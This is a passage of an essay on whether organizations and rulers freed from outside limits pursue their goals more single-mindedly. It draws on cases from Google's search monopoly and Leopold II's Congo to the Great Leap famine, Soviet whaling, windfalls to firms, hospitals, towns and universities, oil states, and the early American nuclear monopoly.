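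Simpson's quotas, which look like restraint, were probably the best way to make money over several decades. A monopoly gave the company a reason to be patient. Its managers also had a stake in the result, because the merger agreement set aside 40% of profits for senior traders in the field. Simpson's traders had less opportunity than the East India Company's officers to do well while their employer went broke, and more reason to want a healthy business in ten years' time.

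### Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. Google handled about 90% of searches in the United States, and about 95% on phones. It spent heavily to keep this position instead of settling into a quiet life. It paid Apple, Samsung and other companies to make it the default search engine on their products, under exclusive agreements that PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies* puts at more than $26 billion a year.

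The judge found that Google could raise the price of text advertisements without worrying about what its rivals charged. Advertisers bid for space in automated auctions, and Google could adjust the rules so that winners paid more. Jerry Dischler, a senior advertising executive, testified that such changes had raised prices by up to 5% for a typical advertiser and perhaps 10% for some searches. An economist testifying for the government estimated that one change had raised prices by about 15%.

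The findings on quality are more mixed. In an internal 2020 study, Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. The judge took this as a sign of monopoly power, but he also found that Google had the best search engine and had kept improving it. So Google could have let quality slide and mostly didn't. Its engineers may have cared about good search results, or Google may have feared that a better rival would eventually appear.

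Emails from the trial show that managers disagreed about how hard to push. In 2019, when revenue was below target, advertising executives asked the search team for help. Ben Gomes, who ran search, objected that his team was getting too involved with advertising, to the detriment of the product and the company. Dischler worried that another disappointing quarter would hurt the share price and the morale of employees who held shares. Dischler's own interests were close to the company's official goal, unlike those of the typical chief executive in Bertrand and Mullainathan's sample. Google's founders hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, so no raider could threaten its managers, yet they still pursued revenue hard. Paying managers in shares may give them much of the motivation that the fear of takeover is supposed to provide.

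In September 2025 the judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) calls the limits he placed on its contracts modest. His final judgment runs for six years, covers certain generative AI products, and requires Google to share some data with competitors. The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, defends the data sharing in a brief that cites the judge's finding that Google's scale is a key reason it is the only real choice as a default search engine.

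Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The Justice Department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, asks the appeals court to reconsider the judge's refusal to ban payments for default placement. The two sides jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

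## Rulers and state agencies that nobody could stop

Some rulers have had nobody above them and few people below who could resist, whereas Google has to obey judges and even the East India Company had to ask the British government for a loan. King Leopold II of Belgium is useful for comparison because he ruled two countries at once, one under tight limits and the other under almost none. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State in central Africa.

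### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls Leopold's reigns in Belgium and the Congo a "nearly-perfect natural experiment" because the ruler's culture, religion and personal history were the same in both. In Belgium, Leopold supported a large public works program in 1886 to relieve unemployment, and a law in 1889 that banned work by children under 12. In the Congo, men working for him whipped, maimed and killed people who failed to deliver enough rubber. Bueno de Mesquita explains the contrast by the size of Leopold's winning coalition, the group whose support he needed to stay in power. Leopold's Belgian ministers needed voters, so he had to support policies that helped many people. In the Congo he needed only hired soldiers and officials, whom he could pay out of what they took.

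Leopold gave a private company the sole right to collect rubber in each of two large concessions, Abir and Anversoise, and he held a majority stake in both companies (Lowes and Montero, 2021, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*).

1. The company set up a post, and its one or two European agents counted the adult men in the surrounding villages.
2. The agents used the count to set quotas. Each man owed about 4 kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks, as a tax. In one area men spent about 10 days out of every 14 in the forest collecting it.
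3. The company stationed 25 to 80 men with rifles at each post and another 65 to 100 armed sentries in the villages. It generally recruited them from other regions, so that they would be willing to use violence.
4. If a man fell short, the sentries could whip him, hold his family hostage or kill him. If a village fell short, they could jail its chief. Records from July 1902 list 44 jailed chiefs around a single post.
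5. Soldiers had to hand in a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove that they hadn't wasted it.

The agents earned more when they collected more rubber. The state's soldiers had low wages and depended on commissions. According to Bueno de Mesquita, they also received rewards for killing "rebels," so they cut off hands indiscriminately to raise their count. Historians estimate that about 10 million people, roughly half the population, died between 1880 and 1920, many from hunger and disease. This is a rough guess because nobody had taken a census beforehand.

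Lowes and Montero also measured the lasting effects of the two concessions, which had operated for only 14 years. The concessions' borders followed the edges of river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages just inside and just outside were probably alike at the start. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside the old borders had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, in a region where the average was about five, and were about 26% less wealthy. Their village chiefs were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected. The companies had killed uncooperative chiefs and replaced them with outsiders who would enforce the quotas, and some of the ruling families may date from that time.

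The villages just outside the borders also belonged to Leopold, so his freedom from voters can't by itself explain why the villages inside did worse. That difference must come from the companies and their quotas, which did a lot of the damage, though his power allowed him to set up that system.

The companies also nearly exhausted the rubber by 1905, although their contracts gave them sole rights for 30 and 50 years. The Hudson's Bay Company had taken more care not to exhaust the beavers where it had a monopoly, probably in part because its traders shared in long-run profits, whereas the agents in the Congo were paid for the rubber they could collect immediately. Competition from rubber plantations abroad was coming, which also gave the companies a reason to hurry.

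Racism could explain Leopold's behavior about as well as coalition size does. He may have cared about Belgians and not about Africans, in which case v in the model was high in one country and close to zero in the other. Bueno de Mesquita quotes a historian, generally hostile to Leopold, who thought the king favored relieving misery among Belgians all his life. That suggests he would have done some good in Belgium even without pressure from voters.

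Bueno de Mesquita answers with the example of Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, depended on a similarly small group of supporters, and also grew rich while his subjects stayed poor. Racism is therefore not necessary for this kind of misrule. But by Bueno de Mesquita's own figures, Leopold was responsible for millions of deaths and Mobutu for hundreds of thousands, and their similar institutions don't explain that difference. Other colonies are also a problem for his explanation. Lowes and Montero note that companies with concessions also used violence in French and British Africa, even though France and Britain had elected governments, but Africans couldn't vote in those elections. A leader who needs many supporters has a reason to treat them well, but that reason doesn't extend to people whose support he will never need.

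Distance probably mattered as well, because it delayed public pressure on Leopold for years. He never visited the Congo, and few Belgians saw what was happening there. The journalist Edmund Morel noticed that ships came back from the Congo with riches but carried little there except weapons. As he and others published evidence, the outcry grew until Leopold had to hand the territory to the Belgian state in 1908. But distance can't explain the killing itself, because the sentries were right next to their victims.

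### Grain quotas in the Great Leap Forward

Leopold wanted money, whereas Mao Zedong started the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to raise China's farm and industrial output very quickly. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed between 16.5 and 45 million people.

Historians broadly agree that the harvest fell and the government took too much grain from the countryside. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that these two causes can't fully explain the famine. Even after the government had taken its share, the countryside as a whole had almost three times the food it needed to prevent mass starvation, but the food was in the wrong places. Death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person, which was not true in normal years.

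Meng and colleagues blame how the government set its quotas. It aimed to take everything a region grew beyond what the farmers needed for food and seed, and it fixed the amount in advance from past harvests. Officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so the figures they used were usually at least two years old. If the crop failed, the quota stayed the same. The table adapts one of their examples, with a harvest one-fifth below expectations.

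| Tons of grain | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Needed by the farmers | 100 | 100 |
| Quota | 150 | 70 |
| Actual harvest | 200 | 136 |
| Left after the quota | 50 | 66 |

The two regions together grow 336 tons, enough to feed themselves and a city that also needs 100 tons. Yet both regions go hungry, and the productive one is worse off. Meng and colleagues calculate that this mechanism accounts for 32–43% of the deaths.

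On this account, much of the famine happened because the government had enormous power to take grain but little ability to find out how much there was. A better-informed government with the same goals might have killed far fewer people. But the real government's ignorance was partly deliberate. In July 1959 the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine. Many other leaders didn't believe him, or blamed local officials for not enforcing the collective system. Mao had also cut meetings of the party's Standing Committee, which made nearly all decisions about grain, from two a week to six a year.

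Other researchers put more weight on officials' ambitions. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces whose leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces whose leaders were alternates, one rank below. Alternates had more to gain from promotion, and their provinces' rate of excess grain procurement was about 3% higher. Kung and Chen linked this difference to about 1.1 extra deaths per 1,000 people. But the *American Political Science Review* warned in an *Expression of Concern* (2023) that the article may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are no longer available. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, tested the idea again with officials who ranked close to the dividing line. The gap in grain procurement between them was three times as large as the average gap, so the idea may be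 right even if the first estimates were wrong.

Fear may have mattered as much as ambition. In 1957 the party had labeled nearly half a million people "rightists" and sent many of them to labor camps. Many were local officials, and criticizing the grain policy was one of the main reasons for the label. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) uses the number of victims in about 1,400 counties to estimate the effect. An increase from 55 to 226 victims in a county is estimated to have made officials 11 percentage points more likely to leave farmers with too little grain to live on, and to have raised the death rate in a famine year from 26 to 28 per 1,000.

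Surviving officials showed their loyalty by reporting greatly exaggerated harvests. The national figure for 1958 was 88% too high. Because quotas depended on reported output, the officials then had to look for grain that did not exist, so they searched homes and accused farmers of hiding food. Between 1957 and 1959 the state increased the amount of grain it took by 40%, while output fell by 13%.

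Meng and colleagues tested several signs of zeal, such as the share of people who ate in communal dining halls, and found that zeal explained very little of the variation in deaths between provinces. The effect on deaths that He and Wu found is also fairly small, so the two studies' findings are similar. Zeal and fear probably made the famine worse, but the rigid quotas look like the larger cause.

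### Whales nobody needed

The Soviet Union signed an international agreement to regulate whaling in 1946 and began breaking it in 1948. *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2014) estimates that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and left about 179,000 of them out of their official reports. In the Antarctic, they reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721. They also reported killing four southern right whales but killed 3,368.

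Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* points out that Soviet whaling, unlike most environmental crimes, was not done to make anybody rich. The Soviet Union badly needed fats and oil after the Second World War, but later it had little demand for whale products, and crews often threw away much of the carcass. They kept killing whales because the state plan gave each fleet a production target. Crews that beat the target got bonuses, and captains who missed it could lose their jobs. Planners often set targets without asking whether there were enough whales to sustain them.

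Suppose a population of 10,000 whales grows by 5% a year, and the plan calls for 500 in the first year. The fleet could catch that many forever. But if planners raise the target by 10% every year, the population will fall to about 6,600 after ten years and about 1,600 after fourteen. In the fifteenth year there won't be enough whales left to meet the target. The fleet will have met its plan fourteen years in a row while destroying its own industry. (The numbers are an illustration.)

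People inside the industry could foresee this. One senior officer told his whalers, "We should leave a desert behind us." When a scientist warned the fisheries minister that later generations would have no whales, the minister reportedly replied that those generations couldn't remove him from his job. It was illegal to reveal the true catch figures, which became public only after the Cold War.

Other countries suspected the cheating but probably not its scale, and they had no inspectors on Soviet ships until 1972. After observers came aboard that year, the large-scale illegal catches stopped. *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) found that some cheating continued. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how a boat that had caught a protected whale would radio ahead so that the factory ship's crew could distract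 the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the whale. Whales were also getting scarce by then, so the observers may not be the only reason the large catches stopped. Still, the timing suggests that even a weak outside limit had a large effect.

### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments' grand plans to improve human life often end in disaster, and that the worst disasters require four conditions together. First, the state simplifies society or nature into categories it can count and control. Second, its leaders hold what Scott called a high-modernist ideology, a great confidence that science and planning can redesign how people live. Third, the state is willing and able to use force to carry out the design. Fourth, the society is too weak to resist.

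| Condition | Congo | Great Leap | Soviet whaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Yes (men counted, rubber weighed) | Yes (grain quotas) | Yes (production targets) |
| High-modernist ideology | No | Yes | Partly (faith in the plan) |
| Force | Yes | Yes | Yes (threats against staff, secrecy laws) |
| Weak society | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

The Great Leap fits Scott's account best. That account concerns schemes meant to improve people's lives, which was not Leopold's aim in the Congo, so the Congo is not a counterexample. But it shows that a state can pursue one target to the point of catastrophe out of greed, without an ideology. Whaling comes close to showing the same thing, since whalers had no ideological reason to wipe out whales.

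Scott's last condition has some independent support. Lowes and Montero mention anecdotal evidence that peoples in the southern Congo with more centralized governments of their own resisted the companies better. The economist Amartya Sen also argued that famines don't happen in functioning democracies, because a free press reports hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it.

But all three cases are disasters, the kind of sample Geddes warned about. Testing Scott's theory properly would require finding governments that met his four conditions and counting how many avoided disaster. Many communist governments in Eastern Europe arguably met all four in the 1960s and 1970s without causing anything comparable to the Great Leap.

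### Pressure from above and rivalry below

In each of these cases the people doing the damage were under orders, and many were afraid. Congolese sentries told a missionary that they would be killed themselves if they didn't bring in rubber. A Chinese county official who reported an honest harvest in 1958 risked being labeled a rightist. A ruler can force subordinates to pursue a goal with at least a certain intensity, much as competition forced firms to in the model. So when a state escapes all outside limits, the people who work for it may be less free than before, and they may push much harder than they would choose to.

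Rivalry among subordinates can raise the minimum further. If the official with the lowest reported harvest gets into trouble, each official has a reason to claim a little more than he expects the others to claim, and no figure is high enough to be safe. Firms compete this way too, but those that promise the impossible eventually disappoint their customers. Chinese officials had to satisfy Mao, who praised the false reports because they helped him silence colleagues who opposed his plan.

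Power at the top is therefore hard to separate from competition below. Mao chose what officials competed over, and he had already punished many of those who might have objected. Kung suggests that Mao also promoted some radical officials just before the Great Leap to spur on the rest. In the Congo, Leopold chose a system that rewarded agents only for rubber. The Soviet case differs because no leader seems to have cared much about whales. Planners set targets, the ministry passed them on, and each level protected itself by meeting them, so the organization could be more single-minded than anyone in it, including the person at the top.

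### What the statistics show

R. J. Rummel, an American political scientist, tried to count every killing by a government in the twentieth century, apart from deaths in battle. In *Death by Government* (1994) he put the total at about 169 million between 1900 and 1987. He attributed about 138 million to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. He concluded that governments with more absolute power kill more people.

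Rummel's figures have serious problems. He gathered published estimates of very uneven quality and chose values between the lowest and the highest, so exaggerated claims could pull his totals up. Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for communist Yugoslavia in 2004 and found them much too high. Rummel replied that one country couldn't overturn the general result. But his figure for the Soviet Union, about 62 million, is also far above most historians' estimates since the Soviet archives opened.

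The totals also depend on what counts as killing. Rummel at first left out the Great Leap famine because he thought Mao had not intended it. In 2005 he changed his mind and added 38 million deaths. If Meng and colleagues are right about the quotas, a large share of those deaths came from a rule that responded too slowly rather than from a decision to let people starve.

The broad ranking holds despite these criticisms. Half the totalitarian figure would still be more than thirty times the democratic one. But the totals are better evidence of how much harm unchecked governments can do than of how a typical one behaves. Rummel attributes about 118 million deaths, or 70% of the total, to the Soviet Union, communist China and Nazi Germany. Most of the century's dictatorships killed far fewer people.

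Later researchers have mostly used human rights reports to score each country's torture, political imprisonment and killings year by year. Christian Davenport and David Armstrong studied the years 1976 to 1996 and found that moving from a harsh dictatorship to a milder one made no clear difference to repression. Repression fell only once a country had passed a fairly high threshold of democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2005, and found that multiparty competition mattered most. Perhaps a ruler who faces only one or two weak limits can get around them.

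The link between democracy and mild government may be weaker than it looks. Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones pointed out in 2014 that some measures of democracy partly count political violence, so those measures are bound to correlate with repression. Civil conflict and the independence of the courts also helped predict how repressive a government would be. Repression is also an imperfect sign of single-mindedness, because a dictator who jails journalists may have no program except staying in office.

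### Rulers who looted or drifted

Bueno de Mesquita thinks most autocrats, among them Mobutu and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, simply looted their countries. Mobutu did have some political aims, including a campaign to remove Western influences from Congolese culture, but he stole so much that his government accomplished little. Lowes and Montero report that it spent only 1.5% of its budget on the large region where the rubber concessions had been. If the official goal of Mobutu's state was to develop the country, his unchecked power made the state pursue that goal less single-mindedly.

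Other rulers have barely governed. The Wanli Emperor of China, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, refused for decades to hold regular audiences with his officials and left many senior posts empty. His power had limits, since he had lost a long dispute with his officials over which of his sons should succeed him, but nobody could make him do his job.

A few autocrats seem to have cared about their people. Bueno de Mesquita mentions Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Deng Xiaoping in China as successful examples, and he thinks Mao also wanted to help the poor. But good intentions don't guarantee restraint. Mao killed far more of his subjects than Mobutu, who wanted much less from his.

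To explain this variety, the economist Ronald Wintrobe distinguished in 1990 between "tinpot" dictators, who want to spend little on staying in office and enjoy themselves, and totalitarian ones, who want as much power over society as they can get. If the economy improves and people become more loyal, a tinpot can relax his control because he already has all the power he needs, whereas a totalitarian ruler will use the extra loyalty to tighten his.

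## Organizations that received money they did not earn

Wintrobe's two kinds of dictator would use the same stroke of luck differently. Other kinds of organizations also get lucky sometimes, as when a company wins an old lawsuit or a town receives revenue from an oil field found off its coast. For a while the organization has more money but the same leaders, staff and official goal, so any change in its behavior probably comes from the money. Selection is also less of a problem than it is with monopolies and dictators, because the organization didn't need to be unusually ruthless to get the windfall.

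A windfall should make an organization pursue its official goal harder if lack of money was holding it back, but let it drift from that goal if a tight budget was keeping it focused. However, a windfall adds slack, which is not the same as power, because the organization still faces the same rivals and laws.

### Eleven companies that won lawsuits

Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, used newspaper indexes for 1980 to 1986 to find 110 companies that had won or lost legal awards. They kept only winners whose award was large and had almost no bearing on their current business, rejecting, for example, companies that still made the product in dispute. The median award among the remaining eleven, after taxes and legal fees, was about $9 million, or 22% of the company's assets. Pennzoil's award from Texaco was by far the largest, at $2.3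 billion.

These companies had few good uses for the money. Investors valued the median company at 52 cents for every dollar of assets on its books, so another dollar put into the business would probably have been worth much less than a dollar. To serve their shareholders, managers should have paid the money out, but they mostly didn't.

| Use of the award | Median share of the award |
|---|---|
| Buying other businesses | 101% |
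| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Extra share buybacks | 15% |
| Investment above earlier levels | 6% |
| Higher dividends | 0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because each is a separate median and because most of the companies also borrowed more. Some purchases were far from the buyer's old business. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection firm. UNC Resources went from mining uranium to training pilots.

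Managers also used buybacks to protect themselves, mostly by buying out large outside shareholders, who might have challenged them. Berkey Photo paid above the market price for the shares of its largest shareholder, which had planned to raise its stake to 45%. Three companies made no significant purchases after the award, and all three merged with other firms within three years. A manager who wanted to keep the company independent therefore had a reason to spend the cash on almost anything.

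Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers wanted their companies to survive with themselves in charge. That seems different from the quiet life Bertrand and Mullainathan found, since buying an oil well takes more effort than leaving money in the bank. The difference may be that new laws protected Bertrand and Mullainathan's managers from raiders, while the managers Blanchard and colleagues studied had to pay for their own protection.

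The spending's cost to shareholders is uncertain. By one measure, the median company was worth $31 million less after three years than it would have been if it had put its investment money into an account earning 10%. By another measure, the loss was close to zero. Most of the eleven companies were also struggling, and a thriving company might have found better uses for its award.

### Hospitals paid to treat the poor

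Private nonprofit hospitals have an official goal other than profit, and they can't legally pay profits to the people who control them. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) compares how nonprofit, for-profit, and public hospitals used new public money.

In late 1990 California set up a program to improve care for the poor. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The next year it received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day it treated a Medicaid patient. The hospitals that qualified at the start had been taking in $3.87 billion a year, and the program gave them another $1.7 billion in its first year.

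Both kinds of private hospital sought the patients who had become profitable. Public hospitals' share of Medicaid patients fell from 42% to 29% in five years. Their share of uninsured patients, whom the program had not made more profitable, rose from 38% to 48%.

For every $100 that private nonprofit hospitals received from the program, their net worth rose by about $85, nearly all of it in financial assets. Their spending on buildings, equipment and running costs didn't measurably rise. For-profit hospitals also saved nearly all of the money. Public hospitals gained nothing, because local governments cut the subsidies they gave them by about $100 for every $100 from the program. Duggan did not trace what those governments did with the savings.

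The program did not measurably improve patients' health either. Infant mortality in California fell during these years, but it fell no faster in places where more newborns on Medicaid had moved from public to private hospitals.

Duggan rejected the idea that people who run nonprofit hospitals are more altruistic than those who run for-profit ones, but his evidence is limited. Private hospitals of both kinds got only $87 million of the first year's money, and the estimates for for-profit hospitals are so imprecise that he could have missed a fairly large difference. A nonprofit might also have saved the money to treat patients later in case the state ended the program, though managers eager to do more for the poor would probably not have waited five years.

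In *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals*, Duggan found that nonprofits responded more strongly to the new payments where for-profit hospitals were common, and he thought this was probably because of competition. This fits Dewatripont and Tirole's model, in which a for-profit entrant can move the nonprofits in its field closer to its own standards.

### Brazilian towns

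A mayor can spend public money more freely than a hospital manager can, as long as voters don't notice. In Brazil, federal payments to towns jump when their population passes certain thresholds, starting at about 10,200 people. Towns just above a threshold are much like towns just below it, except that they get more money. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) compares these towns using reports from federal auditors, who chose which towns to inspect by lottery.

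| Outcome | Average | Effect of 10% more federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors with any irregularity | 79% | Up 4.7 points |
| Mayors with a serious irregularity | 46% | Up 7.3 points |
| Audited money involved in serious irregularities | 2.1% | Up 0.9 points |
| Challengers with a college degree | 44% | Down 2.7 points |
| Mayors re-elected, among those who ran | 59% | Up 4 points |

Brollo and colleagues explain the increase in corruption by arguing that voters see public services but not theft, so they judge a mayor's competence by what he delivers. Suppose voters expect him to be honest. If he steals 10 from a budget of 100, he delivers 10% less than they expect and looks 10% less competent than he is. If he steals 10 from a budget of 200, he looks only 5% less competent. With a larger budget, he can therefore steal more without looking any less competent.

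Some towns learned their audit results before an election and others only afterward, so the two groups could be compared. News of corruption reduced a mayor's chance of re-election, but by less in towns with larger federal payments.

The drop in educated challengers suggests a problem with using windfalls as evidence. If money attracts a different kind of candidate, the people in charge eventually change, and it becomes harder to separate the effect of money from the effect of having different people in charge. However, *Does Oil Make Leaders Unaccountable?*, which also covers Brazilian towns, reports no such decline in the quality of candidates.

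Most of the federal money does not seem to have been stolen. Even if municipalities received 10% more of it, serious irregularities would involve only about 3% of what the auditors examined. Brollo and colleagues also cite a study by Stephan Litschig, which found that larger federal payments in the 1980s raised spending on schools and improved literacy.

Oil money appears to have done less good. In *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?*, Caselli and Michaels (2013) compared 31 coastal areas with offshore oil to 156 without it. Petrobras, the national oil company, pumps the oil far out at sea and hires few local people, so a town gets almost nothing from the oil except a share of the royalties. In 1970, before nearly all the offshore discoveries, the two groups were much alike after adjustment for geography.

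Town governments reported spending about 18 cents of each extra real of oil revenue on housing and urban development, 14 on education and culture, 13 on transportation, 10 on health and 5 on payments to households. Caselli and Michaels found that garbage collection improved, but housing, sewage connections and roads did not. An extra million reais was associated with about three more teachers and two more classrooms five years later, though that finding disappeared in a second test. Average household income didn't measurably rise, and the poorest fifth of households gained only about 10 cents for each extra real.

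They called the gap "missing money" and suspected that mayors and their allies had taken much of it, for themselves or to buy votes. In 2008 prosecutors accused senior officials in Campos dos Goytacazes, the town with the most oil, of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. A scandal in one town doesn't prove what happened in the other areas, and some of the money may have been wasted. The estimates also rely heavily on two areas with very large oil revenues.

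Oil money may go missing more easily than other public money because voters don't know how much of it there is. In a local bulletin's survey of Campos residents, two-thirds of respondents underestimated the town's monthly oil income.

### Rich universities

American universities are funded partly by endowments, which are invested funds built up from gifts. Investment returns vary a lot between similar universities, and much of the variation is luck. Bulman (2025), in *The Effect of Endowments on Access to Selective Colleges and Universities*, used these differences to study what private institutions do when they get richer. Those that got richer spent more on teaching, student services and administration, and gave somewhat more generous financial aid. They also became more selective and rose in the rankings, but did not add undergraduate places.

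*The Effect of College and University Endowments on Financial Aid* (2022) found that colleges with larger endowments enrolled fewer low-income students and students of color. Ithaka S+R's *College and University Endowments* (2018) concluded that institutions with large endowments per student charge lower net prices but don't necessarily enroll a larger share of students in need.

More spending on teaching serves a university's official goal if that goal is to educate its own students as well as possible, but does much less if the goal is to open higher education to more people. An observer who picks the goal after seeing the results can therefore argue either that the university pursued its goal harder or that it didn't.

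In *why don't colleges allocate more resources to access?*, Levine doubts that Princeton, which rejects more than 94% of its applicants, ever deliberately chose to buy prestige. He thinks its priorities result from many groups inside the university making reasonable claims on the money. This is how Cyert and March would expect a coalition with plenty of slack to behave. People who might have applied to a larger Princeton are not part of that coalition.

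In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues found that universities paid out less from their endowments after losses than their own rules called for, but did not pay out correspondingly more after gains. This is less sensible than saving gains to get through bad years, which universities could also do.

Suppose a university's rule is to pay out 5% of its endowment's average value over three years. If an endowment of $1 billion stays level for two years and then falls to $700 million, the average is $900 million and the payout should be $45 million. Averaging already makes the payout fall less sharply than the endowment, yet universities tended to cut payouts further, and they also cut staff. *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (NBER, 2010) reports that universities with more money in hard-to-sell investments made larger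 cuts to faculty and secretaries.

Brown and colleagues called this behavior hoarding. It was strongest when the endowment was close to its value at the start of the president's term, as if presidents didn't want to leave behind a smaller fund than they had inherited. But the charge of hoarding is unproven, because *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts* (2019), which covers more than 700 universities from 1987 to 2009, finds that payouts responded equally to gains and losses.

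### Governments that live on oil

Oil revenue can make a government less dependent on the people it rules. The economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" in 1970 for countries such as Iran, whose governments lived largely on payments from abroad. If a government raises its entire annual budget of 100 from taxes, a tax revolt that halves its tax revenue leaves it with 50. If 80 of that budget comes from oil, the same revolt leaves it with 90. Such a government can ignore protesters more easily, and it can use the oil money to buy support or pay for police. A later section discusses whether AI labor could have a similar effect.

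The political scientist Michael Ross tested in 2001 whether oil hinders democracy, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found some evidence that low taxes and high public spending reduced the pressure for democracy, and that oil states spent more on their security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia had a powerful royal family before it had oil, so oil can't have caused its monarchy. They followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that these countries generally did not become less democratic as their oil income grew. Some of their tests linked more oil to more democracy.

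Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the long history combined two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments took over the industry, and the money began to reach rulers directly. When Andersen and Ross reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil made a move to democracy less likely after about 1980. This is plausible because rulers can't use money that foreign companies keep, but it narrows the claim considerably. Oil seems to help some autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

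Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. Norway already had free elections, a capable civil service and citizens used to paying high taxes when drillers found a giant oil field in its part of the North Sea in 1969. Taxes stayed high, and in 1990 parliament created a fund to save oil income. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline to spend only the fund's expected return, first set at 4% a year and now at 3%. The fund is worth roughly $2 trillion.

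Norway's spending guideline isn't legally binding, and any government could have won votes by spending faster. The restraint therefore seems to come partly from what Norwegian voters and politicians care about, including the welfare of future generations. Democracy alone doesn't explain it, since Britain was just as democratic, found oil in the same sea at about the same time, and spent the money as it came in.

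### Four uses of a windfall

Recipients can use a windfall to pursue their official goal harder, enrich their leaders, protect the organization's survival or take on a wider set of aims. Most did more than one, so classifying them in the table took some judgment.

| Recipient | Main use | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that won lawsuits | Survival | Leaders' gain, wider aims |
| Private hospitals | Survival (savings) | None detected |
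| Brazilian towns with larger federal payments | Official goal, probably | Leaders' gain |
| Brazilian towns with oil | Leaders' gain, probably | Official goal, slightly |
| Rich universities | Wider aims | Survival (disputed) |
| Autocracies with oil | Survival of the ruler | Leaders' gain |
| Norway | Official goal | None obvious |

Protecting the organization or its leaders is the most common main use of the money, but it comes first in only three of the seven rows. The strength of the evidence also varies widely between rows. One rests on eleven companies, another on a single country, and two come from Brazilian towns. Counting the hospitals' savings as prudent planning for future patients would move that row to the official goal, which would then be the most common main use, with three rows against two for protecting the organization or its leaders.

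None of these recipients is known to have used its windfall to pursue its official goal at the expense of everything else. Lack of money is therefore probably not the main thing that keeps organizations like these moderate. Fear of punishment might be, since a hospital with an extra $10 million still has to obey the same laws.

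## Whether restraint survives when the limits are lifted

To find out whether fear of punishment keeps organizations moderate, we need cases in which they had much less to fear. From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so it could have attacked any other country without risking an atomic attack in return. If fear of retaliation was all that held it back, it should have exploited this advantage much more than it did.

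### The American nuclear monopoly

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study by a University of Maryland author for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, describes how the United States could have tried to make its nuclear monopoly permanent. The government could have threatened to destroy one Soviet city after another until the Soviet Union agreed to put its nuclear industry under international control, much the same threat to which Japan had just surrendered.

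A few prominent people wanted something like this. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought a one-sided nuclear war would be better than a later war in which both sides had the bomb, according to *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of the political scientist George Quester's book *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). Quester also lists Winston Churchill, who was out of office at the time, and the mathematician John von Neumann as advocates.

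The idea of preventive war also reached President Harry Truman. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a December 1947 report by a board that had evaluated atomic tests at Bikini. The board wanted the United States to redefine aggression so that it could strike a country preparing an atomic attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent Truman the report with the paragraphs making this proposal marked for his attention, and did not argue against them. But preventive war never became official policy. When General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended it in a 1950 interview, the head of the Air Force removed him from his post.

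In 1946, the United States government proposed the Baruch Plan, under which every country would give up atomic weapons and the United Nations would control nuclear industry around the world. The Soviet Union rejected it. The plan was less generous than it sounds, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, and the United States would probably have won any race to rearm if the agreement collapsed. Still, the United States never threatened other countries to make them accept it.

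### Too few bombs

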